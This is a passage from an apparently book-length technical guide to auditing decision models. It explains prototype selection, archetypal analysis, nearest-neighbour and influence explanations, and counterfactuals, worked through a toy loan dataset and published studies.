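A theorem guarantees that greedy selection of this kind reaches at least 63% of the best possible result if the kernel meets certain conditions. Seminar slides by Jitkrittum (2017), also titled *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, give one set of sufficient conditions. Under these, no two different cases may have a similarity above 1/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3), which is 1/424 for the lender's seven cases and about one in a trillion for the FICO data. With a kernel that narrow, every applicant would count as unlike every other. The method may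 still work well with an ordinary kernel, but these conditions do not guarantee it.

Evidence that criticisms help people is weak. In a pilot study by Kim and colleagues, whose results Jitkrittum reproduces, four participants matched animal pictures to groups, such as red foxes or kit foxes. They were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone and 55% with randomly chosen examples. Adding criticisms raised the average time per question from 1.04 to 1.37 minutes. With only four people and widely varying scores, the gap between 87.5% and 75% could easily be due to chance. The task also tested how well people learned the groups, not whether they could notice a bad decision.

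### Weighting cases for one applicant

MMD-critic summarises a whole dataset and gives every prototype the same weight. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, extended it so that each prototype has its own weight, which cannot be negative. Their method can also use cases from one dataset to represent another. For Robert's comparison, the dataset to represent is a single person. The software then looks for past cases z and weights w that minimise

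k(x, x) − 2 Σ wⱼ k(x, zⱼ) + Σ wᵢwⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ),

where x is the applicant. It proceeds as follows:

1. Select the past case most similar to the applicant and compute its best weight.
2. For every other case y, take its similarity to the applicant and subtract the part that the selected cases already account for, which is Σ wⱼ k(zⱼ, y).
3. Add the case with the largest remainder and recompute all the weights.
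4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are as many cases as the user asked for.

For Ana, the candidates are the four refused training cases, and the kernel is the same as before. The method first selects A, whose similarity to Ana is 0.99. C is the next most similar, at 0.98, but it is so much like A that its remainder is only about 0.05. E's remainder is about 0.06, so the method adds E next. The weights, scaled to sum to 100%, are 94% for A and 6% for E.

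C gets no weight although it is nearly identical to Ana, so the weights don't measure similarity. But the demonstration labels Robert's weights "Similarity to Robert (from 0 to 1)". An officer could conclude that Danielle, at 0.114, has little in common with Robert, when she may just add little to what James already shows. The three weights sum to 0.912. The tutorial scales the weights of five cases to sum to one, so the demonstration may show only three cases from a longer list.

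The tutorial reasonably defends this design on the grounds that an applicant's nearest neighbours might all illustrate the same possible reason for refusal, such as having few satisfactory accounts. ProtoDash avoids repetition, so it can also select someone who resembles the applicant in having high debts.

The drawback is that later selections can be strange. For applicant 1272 in the tutorial, who was refused, one past customer has 78% of the weight. Another, with 6%, has 66 credit inquiries in six months. The last, with 1%, has a risk estimate of 0 and a single account, opened 383 months ago. Gurumoorthy and colleagues regard the least-weighted cases as criticisms, but the tutorial presents all five as the closest profiles to the applicant.

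These odd records also distort the display of what the people have in common. Arya and colleagues rate the match on each feature as

exp(−|difference| / σ),

where σ is the feature's standard deviation, a measure of its spread. The tutorial's code computes σ from the five selected cases alone. The customer with 66 inquiries raises the spread to about 26, so applicant 1272, with five inquiries, appears to match a customer with none at a rating of 0.83. If the spread were 2, the rating would be 0.08. The auditor can avoid this by computing σ from the full training data.

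### When every similar case agrees with the model

All of Robert's comparison cases defaulted because the software looked only among people whose outcome matched the model's prediction for him. Similarly, the tutorial's code separates the training applicants by the network's prediction and selects cases only from the group with the same prediction as the applicant. Three defaults out of three, or five "bad" cases out of five, are therefore no evidence that the model is right.

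In the tutorial, the word "bad" beside each selected case is the network's prediction, not the customer's repayment record. The network is wrong about 26% of the training applicants, so some of the "bad" customers may have repaid on time.

This restriction makes more sense for reassuring staff than for checking a model. Arya and colleagues describe an officer who wants more confidence in the approval of an applicant called Alice, and so looks at similar people the model also approved. Poché and colleagues note that a similar case with a different prediction can confuse the person receiving the explanation. But an auditor can learn more from such a case by asking why the model gave two similar people different answers.

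Karolczak (2025) suggests explaining that a case belongs to one class because it is more similar to that class's prototype than to the other's. An auditor could produce something like this by running ProtoDash once among the refused applicants and once among the approved ones, with actual repayment records alongside the predictions. For Ana, ProtoDash would first select A among the refused and B among the approved, with similarities of 0.99 and 0.75. B earns 4,000 euros more and has missed no payments.

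Even a good match does not show which feature led to the decision. The tutorial concludes that applicant 1272 belongs to a group of rejected applicants with similar delinquency records, and that the officer should therefore refuse. But neither 1272 nor the past customer with 78% of the weight had ever fallen behind on any account, which counts in their favour. When the toolkit searched for changes that would get 1272 approved, it raised the risk estimate, the average age of the accounts and the number of satisfactory accounts.

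### Ana as a mixture of extremes

Archetypal analysis describes a person by comparison with the extremes of the data. Suppose that X is a table with one row for each training case and one column for each feature. The method looks for two tables of shares, S and C, such that

X ≈ SCX.

Each row of C describes one archetype as a mixture of training cases, so CX is the list of archetypes. Each row of S describes one training case as a mixture of those archetypes. The shares in each row are nonnegative and sum to one. The best fit minimizes the sum of squared distances between the training cases and their reconstructions.

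Alcacer and colleagues set out the standard algorithm, which alternates between the two tables:

1. Choose the number of archetypes and a starting position for each.
2. Keep the archetypes fixed, and find the mixture of them that comes closest to each case.
3. Keep those mixtures fixed and update the archetypes one by one. For each, subtract what the other archetypes contribute and find the mixture of training cases that best fits what remains.
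4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops falling.

When there are two or more archetypes, the best-fitting ones lie on the edge of the convex hull. If one is inside the hull, we can move it directly away from another until it reaches the edge. Its old position then lies between the two, so the archetypes can still form every mixture they could before, as well as some new ones, and the error cannot rise. A single archetype fits best at the average of the data.

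The lender's three archetypes, E at (15, 0), H at (15, 4) and G at (90, 0), are the corners of its hull, so the error is zero. Ana is at (34, 1), and her shares follow from simple arithmetic:

- Only H has missed payments. Four payments times H's share must equal Ana's one, so H's share is 0.25.
- E and H both earn 15, and G earns 75 more. G's share is therefore (34 − 15)/75, or about 0.25.
- The remaining share, about 0.50, belongs to E.

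Ana is about 50% E (a low earner with a clean record), 25% H (a low earner who often misses payments) and 25% G (a high earner). D, whom the lender approved, is 35% E, 25% H and 40% G. D and Ana have the same share of H, so they differ only in income.

The shares locate Ana between the extremes, but she does not resemble G in any ordinary sense. Her similarity to G is about 0.0003 with the kernel used earlier, and no sensible selection of prototypes would pair them. An auditor can use prototypes to see which ordinary applicants Ana belongs with. Criticisms can overlap with archetypes, as G and H do here, because unusual cases are often extreme.

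Extreme points are sensitive to errors in the data. If a clerk typed G's income as 900 instead of 90, Ana's shares would become 73% E, 25% H and 2% G, even though her own data had not changed. The FICO record with a risk estimate of 0 could distort an analysis in the same way. An auditor should look at the cases behind each archetype, remove any that are plainly wrong and rerun the analysis.

The number of archetypes also matters. With two archetypes and the lender's features in their original units, the best fit keeps G and puts the other archetype at about (15, 1.5), a mixture of E and H. No real applicant has missed one and a half payments. Ana would be about 75% this invented person and 25% G, and someone with her income and no missed payments would get almost the same shares. A variant called archetypoid analysis uses only real cases as archetypes, but the auditor must still choose how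 many.

Finally, the algorithm can stop at a solution that is not the best. Steps 2 and 3 each solve a problem in which any local minimum is the best solution, but the combined problem is non-convex, so the result can depend on the starting positions. Alcacer and colleagues warn that the method may fail to find the true extremes even when the data contain them. An auditor can start it from many positions and check whether an applicant's shares stay roughly the same. But a provider could also try many starting positions, or different numbers of archetypes, and report only the result that made its decision look most natural.

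### Bringing the model into the comparison

Neither MMD-critic nor archetypal analysis needs a model. *SPOT*, a paper on another way to select prototypes, notes that MMD-type methods can use the cases' features alone. According to Poché and colleagues, this is true of most prototype selection. If the small lender reversed its rule and approved only people who scored below 30, the seven training cases would still have the same archetypes and, under a fixed distance measure, the same prototypes.

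The simplest remedy is to run the selected cases through the model. The lender's prototypes A, E and D score 26, 15 and 35, so one of the three gets a loan. The criticisms G and H score 90 and −25. Scoring criticisms is useful because an auditor would probably miss people like them in a small random sample. With repayment records, the auditor can also check whether the model makes more mistakes about people whom the prototypes represent badly.

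Archetype scores can be combined using the applicant's shares. E, H and G score 15, −25 and 90, and Ana's mixture gives

0.497 × 15 + 0.25 × (−25) + 0.253 × 90 ≈ 24,

which is her actual score. The match is exact, apart from rounding, because the lender's formula adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each unit of a feature. A neural network or a set of decision trees has no such property. If its score for an applicant is far from the weighted average of the archetypes' scores, the model is responding to something that the mixture does not capture, and the auditor has a reason to look more closely.

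An auditor with model access can also use the model to measure the distance between cases. For a model made of decision trees, Karolczak defines the distance between two cases as one minus the share of trees that send both to the same end point. If two welfare recipients reached the same end point in 400 of the 500 trees in Rotterdam's model, their distance would be 0.2. Prototypes chosen by this distance are typical of how the model groups people, whether or not those people's recorded data are similar.

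A similar comparison is possible with a neural network's internal values. *Understanding the Extra Ordinary* (Dreyer, 2024) measures how far the concepts an image classifier uses for one prediction differ from its typical pattern. In tests on three image datasets, large differences helped identify unfamiliar inputs, reliance on misleading cues and faulty data.

Distance inside the model reproduces the model's mistakes. If a lender's model did not use missed payments, E and H would be identical by this measure, and an auditor who relied on it alone would see no problem in treating them alike. An auditor can look for such mistakes by computing both distances and finding pairs on which they disagree. Two applicants with nearly the same records who are far apart inside the model may have received different decisions for a trivial reason. If applicants are close together inside the model despite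 very different records, they may differ in something the model should have used.

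## Image classifiers checked against similar training pictures

An auditor with data access can skip the summaries of the data and look directly for the training cases most like the one in question. Researchers call the result a nearest-neighbour explanation. It takes three steps:

1. Choose a way to represent each case, either by its raw feature values or by values inside the model, and choose a distance.
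2. Find the k training cases closest to the case in question, where k is a number the auditor picks.
3. Compare the labels of those cases with the model's prediction.

If the labels of the similar training cases match the prediction, the training data support it. If the labels are mixed, the case may be hard to classify, or the model may have made a mistake. Much of the research uses image classifiers because most people can compare two photographs quickly. The arithmetic, however, is easier to follow with the small lender's two features.

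### Ana's nearest neighbours

Income and missed payments need a common scale. One option is to divide each feature by its median absolute deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from the middle one. The lender's middle income is 36, and the seven incomes differ from it by 0, 2, 5, 9, 21, 21 and 54. The middle difference is 9, so 9,000 euros becomes one unit of income. The same calculation for missed payments gives 1. The distance from Ana to another applicant is then

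d = |difference in income| / 9 + |difference in missed payments| / 1.

| Case | Decision | Scaled distance from Ana | Distance in raw units |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | refused | 0.22 | 2 |
| C | refused | 0.33 | 3 |
| D | approved | 1.22 | 11 |
| B | approved | 1.44 | 5 |
| E | refused | 3.11 | 20 |
| H | refused | 5.11 | 22 |
| G | approved | 7.22 | 57 |

Ana's nearest neighbour is A, whom the lender refused. The lender also refused her second-nearest neighbour, but one of her three nearest got a loan, as did two of her five nearest. A provider that wanted the decision to refuse Ana to look natural could therefore report only two neighbours.

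Ana's nearest unlike neighbour is D, who has the same payment record and earns 11,000 euros more, which suggests that Ana's income was too low. In raw units, the nearest unlike neighbour is B, who earns only 4,000 euros more but has never missed a payment, so Ana's one missed payment looks like the problem. The distance formula can also change the result. If we keep the scaled features but use straight-line distance instead of adding the differences, B is again the nearest, at 1.09, while D is still at 1.22.

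Both comparisons are accurate, since the lender's score uses both features, but neither gives the smallest change that would have got Ana a loan. She needed 6,000 euros more, not 11,000. Only an altered copy of her application can show this, because no real applicant close to her is exactly on the boundary.

Poché and colleagues warn that where training data are sparse, even the closest cases can be far from the one being explained. An auditor should therefore ask for the distances along with the cases.

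### Searching every layer of a network

Comparing photographs by their raw pixels works poorly, because two pictures of the same dog from different angles may have few matching pixels. Researchers usually compare the values that the neural network computes from each image instead. The network processes an image in layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's. Early layers respond to simple shapes and colours, and later ones to whole objects.

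Most searches for similar images use a single layer near the end. By that point the network has almost computed its answer, so a wrongly classified image may already lie among training images with the wrong label. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, search every layer and check whether the neighbours agree from start to finish. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Run all the training images through the network and store the values that each layer produces.
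2. Run the new image x through the network. At each layer, find the k training images whose values are closest to those of x.
3. For each possible label j, count the neighbours at all layers whose label is not j. This count is the nonconformity, α(x, j).
4. Compute the same count for a separate set of images, called the calibration set, using the true label of each.
5. For each label j, compute pⱼ(x), the share of calibration images whose count is at least α(x, j).
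6. Predict the label with the largest share. That share is the prediction's credibility.

Suppose a network has four layers and k is 75, so a new image has 300 neighbours in total. If 60 of them have a label other than "7", the nonconformity of "7" is 60. If 30 of 750 calibration images have a count of 60 or more, the share for "7" is 30/750, or 4%. When no other label has a larger share, the algorithm predicts "7" with a credibility of 4%. At most about one ordinary image in 25 should score that low, if the calibration images are typical of those the network will be given.

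Papernot and McDaniel tested the algorithm on handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs. Its accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the unmodified networks'. The two approaches differed more on images with no right answer. When a network trained on digits received pictures of letters, it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 33%, while the algorithm's average credibility was 6%. For a house-number network that received photographs of animals and objects, the figures were 52% and 15%.

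The researchers also used credibility to find errors in the test data. They looked for images where the algorithm's label was highly credible but differed from the official one. Some official labels were plainly wrong, such as a 5 labelled as a 1. An auditor could run the same search on a provider's test set before relying on its accuracy figures.

The algorithm is less secure against deliberate attacks. When Papernot and McDaniel altered images to change their neighbours at the first layer, they succeeded with 19.6% of digits and 70.0% of house numbers, although people would also find many of the altered images ambiguous.

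For decisions about people, a more ordinary problem is that the labels can be wrong. If several people similar to a Rotterdam welfare recipient had made honest mistakes that were labeled "fraud", those labels would all support a prediction of fraud, and its credibility would be high.

### Networks that compare parts of a picture

Some networks compare a new image with training images as part of classifying it. ProtoPNet, a 2019 design, learns a set of image parts during training, each taken from a training picture, such as a beak typical of one species. Researchers call these parts prototypes, although they are fragments rather than whole typical cases.

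*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the calculation with a network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. The network divides a picture into a grid and converts each cell into a list of numbers. It measures how similar each cell is to each learned part and keeps the highest score for each part. For each species, it multiplies these scores by a set of weights and adds the results. It predicts the species with the larger total.

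| Learned part | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, picture 1 | Similarity, picture 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total for emperor** | | | 47 | 137 |
| **Total for royal** | | | 115 | 115 |

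The network labels the first picture a royal penguin and the second an emperor penguin. ProtoPNet explains an answer by showing the parts with the highest similarity, and the user sets how many parts to show. If it shows only one part, both pictures get the same explanation, a royal penguin's beak with a similarity of 8, which is evidence against the network's answer for the second picture.

Soria and colleagues address this by adding parts until the explanation guarantees the prediction. The parts appear in descending order of similarity, so no hidden part can score higher than the last one shown. If the explanation of the first picture shows only the royal's beak, every other part could score up to 8. In the worst case, the emperor's total would be 216 and the royal's 120, so the explanation does not guarantee the label "royal". If it also shows the neck patch, with a similarity of 3, no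 hidden part can score above 3. The worst case is then 81 for the emperor and 95 for the royal, so any picture that fits the explanation must get the label "royal".

Two parts are enough for this toy network, but real ones need far more. ProtoPNet explanations in the experiments would normally show 10 parts, but a guarantee took an average of about 25 for a network that recognises cars, 41 for one that sorts small images into ten classes and 239 for one that recognises 200 bird species. Only the network for handwritten digits needed fewer than 10. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all the usual explanations from the networks they tested are misleading.

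That verdict is somewhat severe, because the lists are long partly so that the guarantee covers every combination of similarities the arithmetic allows, including some that no photograph of a bird would produce. A shorter explanation can still leave out parts that changed the answer, and a reader cannot tell when it does. Explanations were also longer for wrong answers. For the bird network, they averaged 352 parts when it was wrong and 217 when it was right, so an auditor might treat an unusually long explanation as a warning.

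*COMiX* (Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that explains each decision by showing the comparisons used to make it. The classifier gives an image a provisional label and picks the internal features most informative about that label. For each feature, it finds the training images with the closest values, and their labels vote on the final answer. The explanation shows the image regions behind the votes. Sivaprasad and colleagues prove that two images with the same explanation must get the same answer if all the votes agree with the provisional label. The proof does not cover split votes, which are the cases an auditor would most want to examine.

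### Predictions that depart from the usual pattern

An auditor who cannot check every image's neighbours can use Dreyer's measure of unusual predictions to find suspicious images. For each training image in a class, the method calculates how much each internal feature contributed to the prediction. It groups these contributions into clusters, and the centre of each cluster represents one typical way of recognising the class. A new prediction is unusual if its contributions are improbable under every cluster for its class. The method also shows which features make a prediction unusual. For one picture of a flamingo, water contributed more than usual and red less.

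For networks trained on birds, the method ranked an unrelated image as odder than a bird picture 98.0% of the time on average, compared with 92.0% for a standard method that uses the network's own probabilities. For networks trained on two broader datasets, a competing method did slightly better than this one.

Dreyer also found a cluster of unusual predictions among training images of cartons, for cartons with cats inside. The network was using the cats' features as evidence of a carton, which nobody had intended.

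Another flaw in the carton class did not look odd, because many of the carton pictures had a Chinese watermark and the watermark was the most characteristic feature of how the network usually recognised cartons. Similarly, the network had learned to associate blur with the label "Windsor tie" because many training pictures of ties had low resolution. When it labelled an unrelated blurry image a tie, the prediction counted as normal.

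Measuring distance from the usual pattern can therefore miss a model's most common mistakes. Rotterdam's model routinely gave higher scores to people with poor Dutch, so a high score for that reason would have looked typical. The number of clusters also affects what gets flagged. When Dreyer allowed more clusters, the cats in cartons got their own, and the method would no longer flag them as unusual. An auditor should examine the typical patterns before using them to judge anything else.

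### Whether similar pictures help people catch errors

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested whether people can use similar images to tell when a classifier is wrong. They showed 320 members of the general public photographs with the classifier's label and confidence score, and asked them to judge whether each label was correct. Some participants also saw the three closest training images with that label. The researchers had subtly altered some of the photographs to make the classifier fail.

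For everyday objects, participants judged 76.1% of labels correctly with the similar images and 72.4% without them. For dog breeds, the images lowered accuracy to 57.2%, compared with 61.7% without them. Much of this drop came from altered photographs. The closest training images often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, and participants who were not dog experts accepted the wrong label. On unaltered dog photographs, weighted to match how often each type occurs, participants with similar images scored 82.9%, more than any other group.

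All participants saw three random training images of the predicted class before each question. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding the closest images to random ones, not the effect of showing examples at all.

A newer experiment tested whether people notice when similar images reveal a bad reason for a decision. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, showed 59 people photographs of trespassers near railway tracks, along with a simulated AI's verdict on whether each situation was dangerous. Five other images showed what the AI had treated as similar. If all five had the same background as the original, that implied the AI was relying on the background, which had nothing to do with danger. The instructions warned participants that too much similarity could mean the AI would fail on new images.

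On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI 60.1 on average when the five images all matched the person's distance from the tracks, and 48.5 when the distance varied. They rated it 55.0 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, a difference that was not statistically significant. Five of the 59 people rated the AI at least five points lower when the background stayed the same, and 14 rated it at least five points higher. The ratings measure opinions of the AI rather than errors caught, but they suggest that a watermark shared by every similar image would not trouble most people.

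People catch more errors when the images they see include alternatives to the model's answer. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 60 people to judge a classifier's bird labels, half of which were wrong. One group saw five similar training images of the predicted species, and the other saw one from each of the five species the classifier ranked most likely.

| | Five images of the predicted species | One image from each of five species |
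|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.3% | 49.3% |
| All judgments correct | 54.6% | 64.6% |

With images of only the predicted species, people did little better than guessing. The software had picked the pictures that made its answer look most plausible, just as Robert's loan officer saw only customers who had defaulted. But people shown images of five species also rejected more correct labels, and this would matter more in normal use, because the classifier was right about 88.6% of the time. If people behaved the same way at that error rate, they would judge correctly about 83% of the time with images of one species and 76% with images of five, so accepting every label would be more accurate than either. The mixed display suits an auditor looking for mistakes, but not staff who have to process every case.

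Typical images can also expose a mistake better than the closest ones. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) reports a study in which 98 people judged whether a classifier had correctly read digits in Kannada, an Indian script that the researchers assumed the participants did not know. People who saw three typical examples of the predicted digit judged 70% of the readings correctly, compared with 65% for people who saw the three nearest neighbours, and were about three seconds faster per image. A clear example of the digit makes it easier to see that the image is something else. No group worked without examples, so the experiment does not show whether either kind was better than none.

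Other kinds of explanation have also had mixed results. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), 1,200 people identified species with help from a model. Adding an explanation to the model's prediction did not significantly improve their accuracy and made them copy wrong predictions more often. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares people who received examples, information about features, both or neither. All four groups were more accurate than the model, which was right 58% of the time. Their estimated gains overlapped, ranging from 1.6 to 12.4 points with examples and from 4.5 to 12.7 points with no explanation.

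These results probably overstate how much similar cases would help with a loan. People can compare a picture of a bird with the examples and notice a different beak, but they can't see from Ana's application whether she would have repaid.

### Similar cases and influential cases

Similar training cases can suggest why a model made a prediction, but they do not show that the cases or their shared features caused it. A widely used network labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", and earlier researchers had used the photograph as an example of bias related to skin colour. Papernot and McDaniel found that, of the ten most similar training pictures with that label, seven showed black basketball players and three showed white ones, which fits the bias explanation. But the pictures also showed a ball in the air, similar in colour to the football.

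To separate the possibilities, Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the ball. The label changed to "racket", and the ten nearest neighbours now all showed white tennis players, mostly dressed in white, on green lawns. Obama's skin colour was the same in both images, so the new label showed that the ball mattered, which the neighbours alone could not have shown. The test does not rule out an effect of skin colour.

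Finding which training cases caused a prediction requires a different calculation. A training case's influence is the change in the output if the developer leaves that case out and retrains the model. Poché and colleagues call the cases with the greatest effect on the trained model "influential instances".

We can calculate influence exactly for a simple model. Suppose another lender trains a model on the decisions in the small lender's table, with 1 for approved and 0 for refused. It fits a weighted sum of income and missed payments by least squares, the standard method for fitting a straight line, and approves anyone who scores at least 0.5. Ana scores 0.367. The table shows how her score changes when the lender refits the formula without one case.

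| Case left out | Scaled distance from Ana | Change in Ana's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | +0.068 |
| C | 0.33 | +0.060 |
| D | 1.22 | −0.077 |
| B | 1.44 | −0.109 |
| E | 3.11 | +0.073 |
| H | 5.11 | −0.078 |
| G | 7.22 | +0.084 |

A and C are the most similar to Ana but have the least influence on her score. G is the least similar and has the second-largest influence. G, with an income of 90, flattens the fitted line, and removing G more than doubles the weight on income. An auditor who looked only at Ana's neighbours would miss that G, a high earner, had lowered her score.

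Leaving out one case at a time can also hide the importance of a group of cases. No single removal gets Ana a loan, but leaving out both A and C raises her score to 0.52. Removing only one of them has little effect because the other still lowers her score.

The lender can refit this formula instantly, but retraining a large neural network once for every training case would take far too much computation. Software instead estimates the effect of removing each case, for example from how strongly the case influenced the model's internal numbers. Such estimates typically assume that removing a case changes the model slightly and smoothly, which may not be true of a large network. They are also hard to check, because if a provider retrains a network once without a particular case and the answer changes, the random starting values may be the reason, as they were in the breast-ultrasound models.

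The accuracy of these estimates depends on the model and the method, so an auditor should treat a list of influential cases as leads. To test the list, the provider would have to retrain the model several times with the highest-ranked cases and several times without them. The output would have to differ more between the two groups of models than among models in the same group.

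## A law-school grades model, and the smallest change that alters a prediction

A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of the input, usually as close as possible to the original, that would have received a different decision. It shows Ana how close she came to getting a loan, whereas similar and influential training cases only suggest what the model responded to. A counterfactual is valid if the model's decision really changes, and minimal if no smaller change would alter the decision. An auditor can check validity with a single query, by submitting the altered version. Minimality is harder to check because the auditor must rule out every closer version, and which versions are closer depends on how the auditor measures distance.

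Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell set out a standard way to compute counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. To train a model, software holds the cases fixed and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its errors are small. To find a counterfactual, it holds the model fixed and adjusts the case. It looks for the altered case x′ that minimises

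λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where x is the original case, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered case, y′ is the wanted output, d is a distance, and λ sets how much it matters to miss the wanted output. The search works as follows:

1. Start with random values for x′.
2. Adjust them step by step to reduce the total.
3. Increase λ and repeat until the output is close enough to y′.
4. Start again from other random values, and keep the best result.

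Repeating the search makes it less likely that the software settles for a poor answer, and the other answers can serve as alternatives.

Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance with the scaled sum already used for Ana's neighbours, which divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation. Minimising this sum tends to leave most features unchanged, while minimising squared differences tends to make small changes to many features. The formula fails for a yes-or-no feature if more than half the cases share one answer, because the median absolute deviation is then zero. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) uses the standard deviation when this happens.

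### Five law students

The first example in the 2017 paper is a neural network that predicts students' grade average in their first year of law school from their earlier grade average, their score on the LSAT entrance test, and their race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. Even this small network has 941 weights. A prediction of 0 means the student's grades will be average, and the researchers asked what would have to change for each of five students to get a prediction of exactly 0. Two of the five had predictions above 0, so their counterfactuals had to lower the prediction.

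The researchers first measured distance as the sum of squared differences in the original units. The software treated race as an ordinary number, so it produced meaningless values for race, such as 0.3 and −1.0. They then ran the search twice for each student, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the closer result.

| Student | Race | Prediction | Earlier grades | LSAT | Race value in the unrestricted search | Result with raw distance | Result with scaled distance |
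|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | white | 0.17 | 3.1 | 39.0 | 0.3 | grades 1.5, LSAT 38.4 | LSAT 34.0 |
| 2 | white | 0.54 | 3.7 | 48.0 | 0.9 | grades −1.6, LSAT 45.9 | LSAT 32.4 |
| 3 | black | −0.77 | 3.3 | 28.0 | −0.3 | grades 5.3, LSAT 28.9, white | LSAT 33.5, white |
| 4 | black | −0.83 | 2.4 | 28.5 | −0.4 | grades 4.8, LSAT 29.4, white | LSAT 35.8, white |
| 5 | white | −0.57 | 2.7 | 18.3 | −1.0 | grades 8.4, LSAT 20.6 | LSAT 34.9 |

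With raw distance, one grade point counts as much as one LSAT point, but it has a far larger effect on the prediction. The software therefore changed the grades most, to impossible values such as −1.6 and 8.4. Dividing each squared difference by the feature's standard deviation brought the grades back to normal values. When the scaled sum was used instead, the grades did not change at all, and each result can be stated in one sentence. For instance, Student 3 would have had an average prediction if she or he had scored 33.5 on the LSAT and been white.

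With race restricted to 0 or 1, the counterfactuals changed both black students' race to white under all three distances. This is direct evidence that the model uses race for these two students. In the original data, student 3 also has better grades and a higher LSAT score than student 5 but a lower prediction, which only race can explain unless the network penalises good marks. Wachter and colleagues add that the influence of a protected feature does not by itself prove unlawful discrimination.

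Race does not appear in the counterfactuals for the three white students, even though they come from the same network. Wachter and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that race was irrelevant, because a counterfactual describes only some of the features a decision depends on.

For Student 2, the unrestricted search brought the prediction down to average by setting race to 0.9 and barely changing grades or LSAT score. The squared distance was about 0.86, and setting race to exactly 1 should have increased it only slightly. But in the published result of the restricted search, the student stays white and the squared distance is about 32.5. The restricted search apparently missed a much closer answer, so a reader could fail to see that race affected a white student's prediction too.

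An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses race should therefore change race directly, as the journalists did with gender in Rotterdam. For systematic bias, Wachter and colleagues themselves recommend large-scale statistical analysis rather than explanations of individual decisions.

### Two ways for Ana to get a loan

Ana scores 24 and needs 30 to get the loan. She would get it with an income of 40, or with her present income and no missed payment. The income change is smaller in scaled distance (6/9, or about 0.67, compared with 1 for the missed payment), but the missed payment is the smaller change in raw units (1 compared with 6). Both counterfactuals are true of the model, so a lender required to explain refusals could send her whichever it preferred.

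The lender's model can also produce impossible fractional values, as the law-school model did for race. If the software treats missed payments as a continuous number, the closest counterfactual has 0.4 missed payments, at a scaled distance of 0.6. As with race, the remedy is to fix missed payments at each whole number in turn and keep the closest result, which is an income of 40.

The choice of λ also matters. With the missed payment left in place, minimising the formula gives an income of 34.4 when λ is 0.01, 39.4 when it is 0.1 and 39.94 when it is 1. The lender would refuse all three. As λ grows, the income approaches 40 but stays below it, because stopping slightly short always reduces the distance. An auditor should therefore run the final counterfactual through the model before relying on it.

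The squared gap also penalises overshooting. Without the missed payment, Ana would score 34, and a search for exactly 30 would cut her income to 30. In *counterfactuals*, a paper on a software package of that name, Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025) avoid this by specifying a range of acceptable outputs. The penalty is zero inside the range and the distance to the nearest edge outside it. The lender's range would be every score of 30 or more.

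### Copying values from an approved applicant

Step-by-step adjustment works best when the software can calculate how a tiny change in each feature moves the output. It can do this for a neural network if it has the model file, but the output of decision trees moves in jumps. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022), in *NICE*, describe a method that works with any classifier. It needs only the ability to submit cases, and training data with recorded outcomes:

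1. Find the nearest unlike neighbour whose recorded outcome matches the model's prediction.
2. List the features on which this neighbour differs from the person.
3. For each of these features, make a copy of the person's case with the neighbour's value, and run it through the model.
4. Keep the best copy. If the decision has changed, stop. Otherwise, repeat step 3 from this copy with the remaining features.

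The search always succeeds, because if nothing else works, it ends with the neighbour's own values.

For numerical features, NICE divides each difference by the feature's range, which is 75 for income and 4 for missed payments in the lender's data. If B and D both repaid their loans, D is Ana's nearest unlike neighbour, at a distance of 0.15, and B is at 0.30. D differs from Ana only in income, so NICE copies D's income of 45 and stops. The resulting counterfactual is valid, but its income is 5,000 euros higher than Ana needs. It also matches D's record exactly, so the lender would be telling Ana another customer's income.

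Suppose the auditor instead starts from B, the nearest unlike neighbour in raw units. B has an income of 38 and no missed payments. One version of NICE, designed to change few features, copies whichever of B's values raises the score most. B's income would add 4 points and B's payment record would add 10, so NICE removes the missed payment and stops.

Another version of NICE is designed to keep the distance short, so it divides each gain by the distance it adds. Changing income now adds 75 points per unit of distance, compared with 40 for the payment record. NICE copies the income first, but that brings Ana's score to only 28, so it copies the payment record too. It ends at B, farther from Ana than the answer that changes one feature, because it takes the best next step each time and never undoes an earlier one.

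Brughmans and colleagues tested the method on 40 datasets and report that it outperformed competing methods on the number of changed features, distance and plausibility. Versions that did well on plausibility did less well on the other two.

### Few changes, realistic values and things people can do

Developers add further demands to the search, either as penalties or as fixed rules. To limit the number of changed features, Virgolin and Fracaros (2023), in *On the robustness of sparse counterfactual explanations to adverse perturbations*, add a fixed charge for each one. The total to minimise becomes

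(sum of the absolute changes) + λ × (number of changed features).

A higher λ makes the software tend to choose one large change over several small ones, on the grounds that a person can work on only a few things at once.

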